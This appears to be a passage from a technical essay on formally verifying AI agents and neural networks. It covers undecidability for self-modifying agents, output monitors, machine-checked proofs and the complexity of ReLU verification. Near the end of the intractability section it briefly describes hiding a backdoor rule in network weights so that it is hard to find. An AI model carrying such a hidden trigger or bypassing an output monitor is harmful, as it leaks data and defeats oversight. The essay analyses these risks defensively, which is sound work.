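An agent with tools may also be able to rewrite its own code, so a proof about its current version may not apply to the next one. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after the next change. For example, suppose an agent's current version only confirms receipt, but its next version will run a program T stored in its files and then leak a record. The next version is safe if and only if T never halts.

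Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. He adds that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would itself need a supervisor. But his theorem, like Rice's, is about a method that works in every case, and some systems can keep changing and still have a guarantee. For example, the email agent might be able to rewrite all its code except a small separate program that controls everything leaving the company and can send only the fixed confirmation. The agent may do something new inside the company every day, but if it cannot alter or bypass that program, a single proof about the program covers every later version of the agent.

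## Methods for undecidable properties: restrict the system, approximate it, or prove one case

Despite Rice's theorem, the company can still check agents for leaks, but each method has a limitation. It can consider only a class of agents for which a decision procedure exists. It can use a checker that never passes a leaking agent but rejects some safe ones. Or it can look for a proof about the one agent it wants to buy, without knowing in advance whether anyone will find one.

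### Systems that halt by construction

In some programming languages, every program halts. The simplest of these languages have only loops of the form "repeat n times", where n is fixed before the loop starts. The Linux kernel applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into it, and rejects any that its checker cannot show will halt.

Such a language always leaves out some programs that would also have halted. Suppose a computer can list all the language's programs that turn one number into another, as P₁, P₂, P₃, .... Another program can then take a number n, run Pₙ on n and add 1 to the result. It always halts, because Pₙ does. But no program on the list computes the same function. If P₇ did, for example, its result for input 7 would have to be one more than itself.

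This loss hardly matters in practice. A programmer can make any program halt by adding a counter that stops it after 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take 585 years at a billion steps a second.

For the same reason, the company learns little about leaks from knowing that an agent halts. The agent described earlier leaks a record if an email is a correct transcript of a program running until it halts. That agent halts on every email, but whether any email can make such an agent leak is undecidable unless the company limits the length of emails.

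Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that provably halt. An ordinary neural network is a finite stack of layers, each of which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, so it always halts. For inputs of a fixed length, an algorithm can then decide whether the judge, the program that approves or rejects outputs, would approve every output, though this again takes an impractical amount of computation.

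Agents call the model in a loop and may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit such as 2⁸⁰ steps, which they consider tractable, although a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need 38 million years to reach it. They also suggest about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one.

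Developers could make almost all of a current agent halt in this way. The program that calls the model can stop after a set number of calls and put a time limit on every tool. If the agent keeps notes from one run to the next, the limit on calls has to cover the whole series of runs, because the series would otherwise be an endless loop.

But an agent that stops after 1,000 steps can still leak a record at the third. Halting is easy to guarantee from the parts, because if two programs halt, running one after the other also halts. The email rule can fail when parts are combined. A component that can only look up records never leaks one, and neither does a component that can send mail but has no access to records, but the two can leak records once they are connected. Melo and colleagues' larger aim, a set of systems aligned by construction, requires parts that have been proved aligned and ways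 of combining them that preserve alignment. They do not prove that a trained language model, the main component of current agents, is aligned.

Melo and colleagues do describe one construction that works without any knowledge of the network. A judge checks each output before it is sent, and the system replaces any rejected output with a fixed, approved one, which for the email agent could be the confirmation of receipt. The complete system then always satisfies the judge, but it has to run the judge every time and sends some useless replies. Melo and colleagues require the network to halt, but the email rule holds even if it doesn't, because an agent that hangs sends nothing. Like any runtime monitor, the judge must see everything that leaves the company.

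Programming languages can also guarantee some properties other than halting. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as that each voter can vote only once. A language can enforce a universal property by refusing to compile any program that might violate it. Rust prevents many memory errors this way. The email rule is specific to the company, so no general-purpose language has it built in.

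### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyses a program by calculating with descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Cousot and Cousot (1977) presented it in *Abstract interpretation* as a single approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Cousot writes in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that tools based on it must approximate because of undecidability.

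The following loop contains two instructions that would leak a record:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    if i == 12: send_record()
    if i == 5:  send_record()
    i = i + 2
```

When the program runs, i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 inside the loop, so neither instruction ever takes effect. An interval analysis tries to prove this without running the program. It tracks only a lower and an upper limit for i, and searches for limits that hold at the start of every round.

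Before the first round i is 0, so the interval is [0, 0]. After one round i could be 0 or 2, which gives [0, 2], and after another [0, 4]. Continuing like this might never finish on a loop that has no fixed end. So when the upper limit grows, the analysis replaces it with infinity, a step called widening, and continues with [0, ∞). This interval is far too large, but the analysis can shrink it. The body of the loop runs only if i is below 10, so inside the loop i lies in [0, 9]. Adding 2 gives [2, 11], and together with the initial value 0 this gives [0, 11] at the start of a round. Repeating the calculation gives the same interval, so the analysis stops.

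Since 12 lies outside [0, 9], the analysis proves that the first instruction never sends a record. But 5 lies inside the interval, so the analysis reports a possible leak at the second instruction. This is a false alarm because i is always even, but an interval cannot leave out the odd numbers between its endpoints.

The developer can remove this alarm by making the analysis also record whether each number is even or odd. Zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 5 is odd, so i never equals 5. By Rice's theorem, the improved analysis will still raise a false alarm on some other safe program. But it never passes a leaking program, because each description covers every value that i can actually take, and any extra values can only cause alarms.

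For the email agent, an analysis could label each piece of text "free of customer data" or "possibly containing customer data". A fixed sentence gets the first label. The result of a database lookup gets the second, and so does any text that the program assembles from such a result. Once the language model has read a record, the analysis must also give the second label to anything the model writes. It will therefore reject every agent whose model reads records and writes the outgoing mail, much like the strict rule that the company considered at the start. To pass any of these agents, the analysis needs a finer description of what the network does with its input. Bound propagation, which carries intervals through a network's layers, is one attempt to provide it.

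### Finding a proof and checking it

A person can prove in a few lines that the loop above never leaks. The variable i is even before the first round, and adding 2 keeps it even, so it never equals 5. It also never equals 12 inside the loop, because the loop runs only while i is below 10. The statement "i is even" is an invariant, meaning it holds at the start of every round. The rest of the proof is routine once somebody has found the invariant, but no general method finds a suitable one for every loop.

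A proof assistant is a program for writing such proofs in a formal language and checking them. The best known are Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules.

Finding the steps of a proof is much harder than checking them. If 100 rules or known theorems apply at each point, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, but the kernel has to check only 20 steps to confirm a correct sequence. No program can calculate, in general, how long a proof may have to be. If one could, searching up to that length would settle which statements have proofs, which is also undecidable. So someone who has searched for a year without success doesn't know whether the proof is longer than expected or doesn't exist.

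For decades, experts had to supply the proof steps. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites two landmarks from 2005. Georges Gonthier proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, in about 60,000 lines of Rocq, and the CompCert project showed that people could prove a realistic C compiler correct. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the coding agent Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone when it first appeared, but it still needed an expert as its "project manager".

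By September 2026 the model needed far less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

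To accept the result, a reader has to understand the statement and trust the checker, without having to read the 13 million lines or trust their author. But checkers can have errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a short, bogus proof appear as checked in Lean. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It gives no reason to think that Claude's proof is wrong, but it shows why the trusted part of a proof assistant should be small.

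### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same division of labour to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

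The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library and reports whether anything goes wrong. A computer runs it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. For 239 of these tests, Anthropic wrote the expected outcome as a statement about all inputs.

According to EconoTimes, the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program accesses memory it should not, for example just past the end of a list. An assertion is a condition that the programmer has written into the code and that should hold whenever the program reaches it.

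A program that exits has halted, so each proof also answers a halting question for one program. These questions are technically decidable because the inputs and the modelled memory are limited, but there are more than 10 to the power of 150 million inputs under 64 MB, too many for any computer to try. A proof can cover them all at once, just as "i is even" covers every round of the loop, and it would also work if the input had no size limit.

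The statement concerns machine code for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them against a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. In the model, each program has a single thread, so it carries out one sequence of instructions at a time, and it includes all the library code it needs. The proofs therefore do not cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

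Proofs about machine code do not depend on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason for working at that level, and another is that the method then applies to any programming language. But compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code, which the RISC-V proof does not cover. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used. Leip presents what the companies Zellic and V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process on x86.

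The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Almost no software project could afford to pay experts to write proofs this long.

While trying to construct the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years, and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. Random testing finds such a bug only if an input triggers it. If the trigger is one particular value of a four-byte field, purely random inputs will contain it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Fuzzers improve on this by keeping inputs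 that reach new parts of the code, but they give no information about inputs they never try. A proof has to cover that value explicitly, because the kernel rejects an argument that leaves out a case. If the program fails in that case, the proof cannot be completed, and the step that fails helps to locate the bug.

Claude failed to prove the property for some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these targets, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes. An unproved target may contain a bug, or it may be correct and have a proof that nobody has found.

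Other properties need more elaborate specifications. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the main implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

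Some projects instead prove theorems about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents used Lean to rewrite functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. They compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only tests connect the copies to the original, so a theorem about a copy could be false of the real program if the two differ on an untested input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification.

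### Ordinary code and trained networks

The October proofs cover code that people wrote, and they would not establish how a neural network behaves. A language model consists of a program that multiplies and adds numbers, and billions of weights, which are numbers set by training. Somebody could prove that this program never crashes, whatever the weights are. The proof would hold both for a model that leaks customer records and for one that never does, because both use the same program.

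A proof about leaks would have to use the weights. This is logically possible, since the weights are a long list of numbers and the kernel can check calculations with them. But a proof about ordinary code can usually build on the programmer's reason for expecting the code to work, for instance that a counter stays below the length of a list, and training doesn't supply such reasons. The fuzz tests also provided an exact property to prove, that the program doesn't crash, whereas nobody has written an exact specification for much of what people want from a language model. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues for spending more on proofs about ordinary code. It predicts that they will reduce the short-term risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and explicitly does not claim that they solve AI safety in general.

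For the email agent, these methods are most useful outside the model, in a small program that controls all outgoing mail, like the one proposed above for an agent that rewrites its own code. This program could search each message and block any that contains data from the customer table, instead of allowing only a fixed confirmation. A proof assistant can confirm that the program checks every message. The proof would cover only what the search looks for, so a reply that spells out a customer's phone number in words could still get through.

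## Intractability: properties that can be decided only at great cost

For a single neural network with inputs of a fixed size, an algorithm can decide whether any input produces a forbidden output. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the algorithm fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly check whether that function ever produces the forbidden output. The algorithm must repeat this check for every combination of on and off units, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and large networks have millions of units.

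Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation needed to answer a question grows with the size of the problem. It explains why nobody has found a fast method that works for every network, but some writers on AI safety overestimate how much it implies about any particular network.

### What a quick check can confirm

An algorithm counts as fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. For an input of length 100, n³ steps is a million, while 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

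The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a fast algorithm can check. Suppose emails have a limited length and the email agent stops after a limited number of steps. Then "does some email make this agent leak?" is in NP, because anyone who knows an email that causes a leak can prove the "yes" by running the agent on it.

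The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. The company's question, whether the agent is safe on every email, is in coNP because a single leaking email proves that the answer is "no". A log of the agent's safe behaviour on every permitted email would prove that the answer is "yes", but it is far too long to check. Nobody knows whether every question in coNP also has short certificates for "yes". If so, NP and coNP would be the same class.

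PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a fixed number of moves. A winning strategy would prove that the answer is "yes", but it must include a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, so it can be exponentially long. PSPACE includes P, NP and coNP.

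A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

### Turning a formula into a network

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. For neural networks, the known problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that each join three variables or their negations, such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, while an algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.62ⁿ.

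Take the formula with these three clauses:

- a or b or c
- not a or not b or c
- not a or b or not c

The network representing it has three inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three inputs are 0, this is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the result is 1. When a variable such as a is negated, the network uses 1 − a instead, so the second clause becomes 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1) and the third becomes 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1).

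These three terms alone are not enough, because the network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, each clause term equals 1 for any 3-SAT formula, even one that cannot be satisfied. The construction therefore subtracts a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. The penalty is x up to ½ and 1 − x above that, so it is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

The network's output is the sum of the clause terms minus the penalties:

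| a, b, c | Clause terms | Penalties | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 1, 1, 1 | 1½ | 1½ |

A clause term never exceeds 1 and a penalty is never negative, so the output reaches 3 only if every clause term is 1 and every input is 0 or 1. The input 0, 1, 0 produces an output of 3, so the formula is true when b is true and the other two variables are false.

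Suppose an agent sends out a customer record whenever this network's output reaches 3. Finding an input that causes a leak then solves the formula, and proving that no such input exists proves that the formula has no solution. The same translation turns any 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer of 2n + m units, so the translation takes little time. A fast method for finding violating inputs in every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

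### The original proof and its repair

In their 2017 paper on the verification program Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that finding an input for which a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) reports errors in both halves of the proof.

One error concerned the penalty for fractions. The original proof used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small number ε, and the network accepted an input if this sum was at most ε. The aim was to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but the network accepts every input between 0 and 1. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are zero, so it accepts ½. As a result, every formula appears to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty term with the negative of the penalty above, which is zero only at 0 and 1.

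The other error was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate. But an input to an idealised network is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so it was not clear that a short certificate always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of units that are on. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and a fast algorithm can find a violating input if there is one. Known results about linear problems guarantee that this input has a short description, which fills the gap in the original argument.

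Their proof also shows that the problem is easy when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. A computer can then try every combination of units being on or off, and the total time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

### Simple networks are not easier

Restricting the network's structure does not help much. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

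*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that restricting verification to small changes to one particular input does not make it easier, even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The proof starts from a graph, a set of points with links between some of them, in which each link has a positive or negative weight. It is NP-complete to decide whether the points can be split into two groups so that the weights of the links between the groups add up to more than zero. The network has one input for each point. For each link, it multiplies the weight by the distance |x − y| between the two inputs that the link connects, then adds up the results. A ReLU network can compute this distance as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

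If the points in one group get the input 1 and the others get 0, the output is the total weight between the groups. Froese and colleagues prove that the output is positive for some input if and only if some grouping has a positive total. Dividing all the inputs by a thousand also divides the output by a thousand, so it stays positive. Therefore, if the network has any violating input, it has one arbitrarily close to zero, and shifting the inputs gives the same result around any other point. Restricting verification to a tiny region therefore doesn't make the problem easier.

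The type of unit matters more, because it affects whether exact verification is known to be decidable. It is decidable for ReLU networks because they consist of linear pieces. Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if a question about the exponential function, which Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, has a positive answer. The question was still open when they wrote, but it matters only for networks that compute with exact real numbers, because verification is decidable with finite precision.

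### Networks with rounded numbers

Developers often quantise a network, rounding its numbers to a few bits to make it faster and save memory. Tesla, for instance, designed its Autopilot Hardware 3.0 for 8-bit networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard and concluded that it is harder than verifying networks with exact numbers.

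That conclusion holds only under two assumptions, which *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) separates. First, the specification can refer to individual bits of the output, while most verification tools use specifications made of linear inequalities. Second, the number of bits is a separate part of the problem, written as an ordinary number, so ten digits can specify a width of billions of bits. A violating input may then be exponentially longer than the statement of the problem, so it no longer serves as a certificate that can be checked quickly.

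If either assumption fails, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact numbers. If both hold, it is PSPACE-complete for the fixed-point numbers that Henzinger and colleagues considered. A company with a finished 8-bit network doesn't face the PSPACE-complete problem, because the width is already part of the network and each input is short. Rounding therefore doesn't move the verification of such a network into a higher complexity class, but verification can still be hard.

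### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Even if P and NP differ, the best algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables might need 2ⁿ steps or only 2 to the power √n. With 10,000 variables, 2 to the power √n is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still too many steps for any computer.

Many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to be more precise. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c greater than 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved it false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that, for any c greater than 1, needs fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal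 Claude model found its core without human input.

The hardness proofs for ReLU networks do not use the hypothesis. They translate formulas into networks, and the translation is correct even if 3-SAT takes far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, so finding a violating input is still NP-complete. Cook also points out that P versus NP remains open, because as far as anyone knows, 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time.

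More precise statements about running time do lose their support. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units each, a computer can list all the regions in which the network is linear, and there are at most about n to the power k × d of them. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the limit is about 10,000 regions for two inputs, which are easy to list, and 10¹⁰⁰ for 50 inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, used the hypothesis to conclude that no algorithm can do essentially better than this listing. That may still be true, but their argument no longer proves it.

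Another result in the same paper still holds, and it does not depend on the hypothesis. The paper translates the problem of finding a clique, a group of points in a graph that are all linked to each other, into a question about networks. Larger cliques need networks with more inputs. If the exponent in the running time of verification did not have to grow with the number of inputs, then the exponent for finding cliques would not have to grow with their size either.

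In practice the refutation has not made verification faster. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the new method to save time. Someone may still find a more practical algorithm. If the hypothesis had been true, any such algorithm would have needed exponential time.

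Settling for approximate answers often doesn't help. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI also proved in October 2026, implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Froese, Grillo and colleagues had already shown, without that conjecture, that estimating a ReLU network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. This is because even an estimate that could be a thousand times too low would show whether the largest output is above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

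### From hard networks to deployed systems

Some writers infer from such theorems that nobody can verify powerful AI systems. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, and concludes that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe.

The proof builds a system from a logical formula. In the email example, the agent reads a list of true and false values from each email, checks whether they make the formula true, and leaks a record if they do not. The agent is safe if and only if the formula is true for every list of values, and deciding this for arbitrary formulas is coNP-complete. But it is easy for many formulas, such as "a or not a", which is always true, so the agent never leaks.

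Assuming that P and NP differ, the theorem therefore rules out a fast method that works for every system. It does not set a minimum time for any particular system, just as Rice's theorem does not rule out a verdict on any particular agent. Yao's conclusion would also require showing that the networks people train and deploy are among the hard ones.

Problems without a known fast algorithm can be easy in nearly all the cases that arise in practice. One example is graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. László Babai found an algorithm with a much better worst-case guarantee than earlier ones. According to the blog post *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai himself says that his algorithm cannot compete with existing programs, which almost always solve the problem extremely well.

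Trained networks may be easier to verify than the networks in the hardness proofs. In the network for the three clauses, the unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1) is on for inputs above ½ and off below, so a verifier must consider both cases. In a trained network, many units may be always on or always off for the inputs that matter. If only 20 units can switch, the verifier has to consider at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, even if the network has thousands of units. Trained networks are not guaranteed to have this structure, so each one has to be examined to find out.

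Henzinger and colleagues noted in 2020 that verification tools could handle networks well beyond toy size, even though the problem is NP-complete. But the largest networks verified by then were still tiny compared with those used to recognise images, they noted. NP-hardness alone does not explain that gap, since a method whose running time grew only with the cube of the network's size would also be too slow for a network with billions of weights.

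Yao anticipates the objection that the theorem concerns only the worst case. He replies that capable systems are powerful optimisers, which will search for rare situations and so turn "every deployment into a worst-case scenario". He adds that good average behaviour is not enough, because a single failure of a very capable system could be catastrophic.

Both replies are reasons to worry about the worst input, which the company already does by requiring that no email cause a leak. The theorem, however, is about the worst system, the one whose safety is hardest to decide. An attacker who tries millions of emails makes it more important to cover every email, but doesn't change the agent's network or lengthen a proof about it. Yao also argues that a system may behave well in tests and differently later. That would be a serious problem for testing, but it doesn't concern how long a computation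 takes.

Yao extends the theorem to systems that are allowed a small error rate, provided it is lower than the smallest nonzero error rate a system can have. A system that meets such a tolerance makes no errors at all, so the question is the same as before. Yao puts the limit at roughly 2⁻ᵐ, where m measures how many different behaviours the system can express. This limit shrinks as m grows, and at m = 30 it is already slightly below one in a billion. The theorem therefore does not apply to a tolerance of one in a billion for more complex systems, although Yao says that it does. At that tolerance, a verifier can estimate the error rate from a random sample of inputs, and the number of tests depends on the tolerance, not on the size of the network.

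Someone can deliberately make a deployed agent hard to verify. Suppose its instructions include a difficult 3-SAT formula and a rule to send the customer table to anyone who emails a solution. Deciding whether any email can cause a leak is then exactly as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. A reader of the instructions would notice this rule, but someone who trains a network could hide a similar one in its weights and use methods from cryptography to make it hard to find.

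## Methods for intractable properties: how neural network verifiers work

No known algorithm is fast on every ReLU network, but a verifier can often prove or disprove a property of a particular network without trying every combination of units being on or off. It calculates bounds on each unit's output, and it checks a unit's on and off cases separately only when those bounds are too loose to prove the property.

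### Bounding and splitting

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is the interval analysis used earlier on a loop (a form of abstract interpretation), but here the intervals pass from layer to layer. Researchers call it bound propagation, and it takes little more computation than running the network twice.

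The limit of 2 does not prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because no input produces 2. That would require both units to output 1, but whenever one is on, the other is off. The intervals don't capture this connection because they bound each unit separately.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first unit outputs x₁ − x₂ and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, so y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

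This method is called branch and bound. When the bounds for a case are still too loose, the verifier splits that case again on another unit. It stops when it has proved the property in every case or found an input that violates it. It always stops for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed, but each additional unit it splits on can double the number of cases. A verifier that calculates bounds without splitting is fast and sound, but incomplete.

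### Linear bounds

Tighter limits mean fewer splits. Instead of a fixed number, a verifier can use a straight line as the limit. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output is never more than (z + 1)/2, the line that rises from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1. For the network above, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so linear bounds prove the property without any split, which intervals could not do.

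As a lower limit on ReLU(z), the verifier can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and the choice of α affects how tight a bound it can prove. For example, the penalty x − ReLU(2x − 1), from the network that represents logical formulas, is never more than ½ for x between 0 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the verifier can only show that the penalty is at most 1. With α = ½, it can show that the penalty is at most x − ½(2x − 1), which equals ½ for every x.

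Sometimes no choice of lines is good enough. Consider the formula with the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". It has no solution, because each choice of true and false breaks one clause. In the translation described earlier, the network's output is

4 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) − penalties,

and we want to prove that it never reaches 4. When a and b are both ½, the four ReLU terms are zero. The penalties are really ½ each, but the linear bounds allow them to be zero. The best provable limit is therefore 4.

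Splitting the problem once, at a = ½, solves this. If a is at least ½, its penalty is 1 − a. ReLU(a − b) is at least a − b, and ReLU(a + b − 1) is at least a + b − 1, so together they subtract at least 2a − 1. The remaining terms cannot raise the output, so it is at most 4 − (2a − 1) − (1 − a) = 4 − a, which is at most 3.5. The same argument gives an upper bound of 3.5 when a is at most ½.

Larger formulas can require checking exponentially many cases, but moderately large ones are often manageable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables. Three verifiers gave the right answer for every network.

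### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the link between each ReLU unit's input and output. It then repairs units whose input and output violate that link, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing.

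Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and either recommends a turn or reports no conflict. One property to verify is that a network never reports "no conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

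Later verifiers rely more on bounds. CROWN (2018) passes linear bounds through the network, and α-CROWN searches for the best slopes α by gradient steps, much as developers train a network. β-CROWN (2021) adds a way to use what the verifier knows from earlier splits. In the case where x₁ is at least x₂, for example, the program still has to work out that the second unit is off, since the input intervals alone would allow x₂ − x₁ to be as large as 1. But x₁ − x₂ is not negative in this case, so adding any positive multiple of it can only raise a limit:

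x₂ − x₁ ≤ x₂ − x₁ + β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the second unit is off. The program finds good values of β by gradient steps too. Graphics processors are built for such calculations and can handle many cases at once.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It received the top score at VNN-COMP (2021), the second edition of a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, and won again in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each, proving 139 of the properties and finding violations of the other 47. Two other verifiers also settled all 186. Faster hardware explains part of the progress since 2017, but no hardware could try all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units.

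Exact solvers such as Reluplex can take exponential time. α,β-CROWN can too once it starts splitting the problem into subproblems, although a single pass of computing bounds takes polynomial time. Agarwal's description of α,β-CROWN as running in polynomial time on limited input regions is true only of that single pass.

Linear bounds also work for smooth units such as the sigmoid. These units have no on and off states, so the verifier splits the range of a unit's input into shorter intervals. Verifiers answer many individual questions about such networks this way, whether or not exact verification is decidable for all of them.

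### What verifiers can prove in practice

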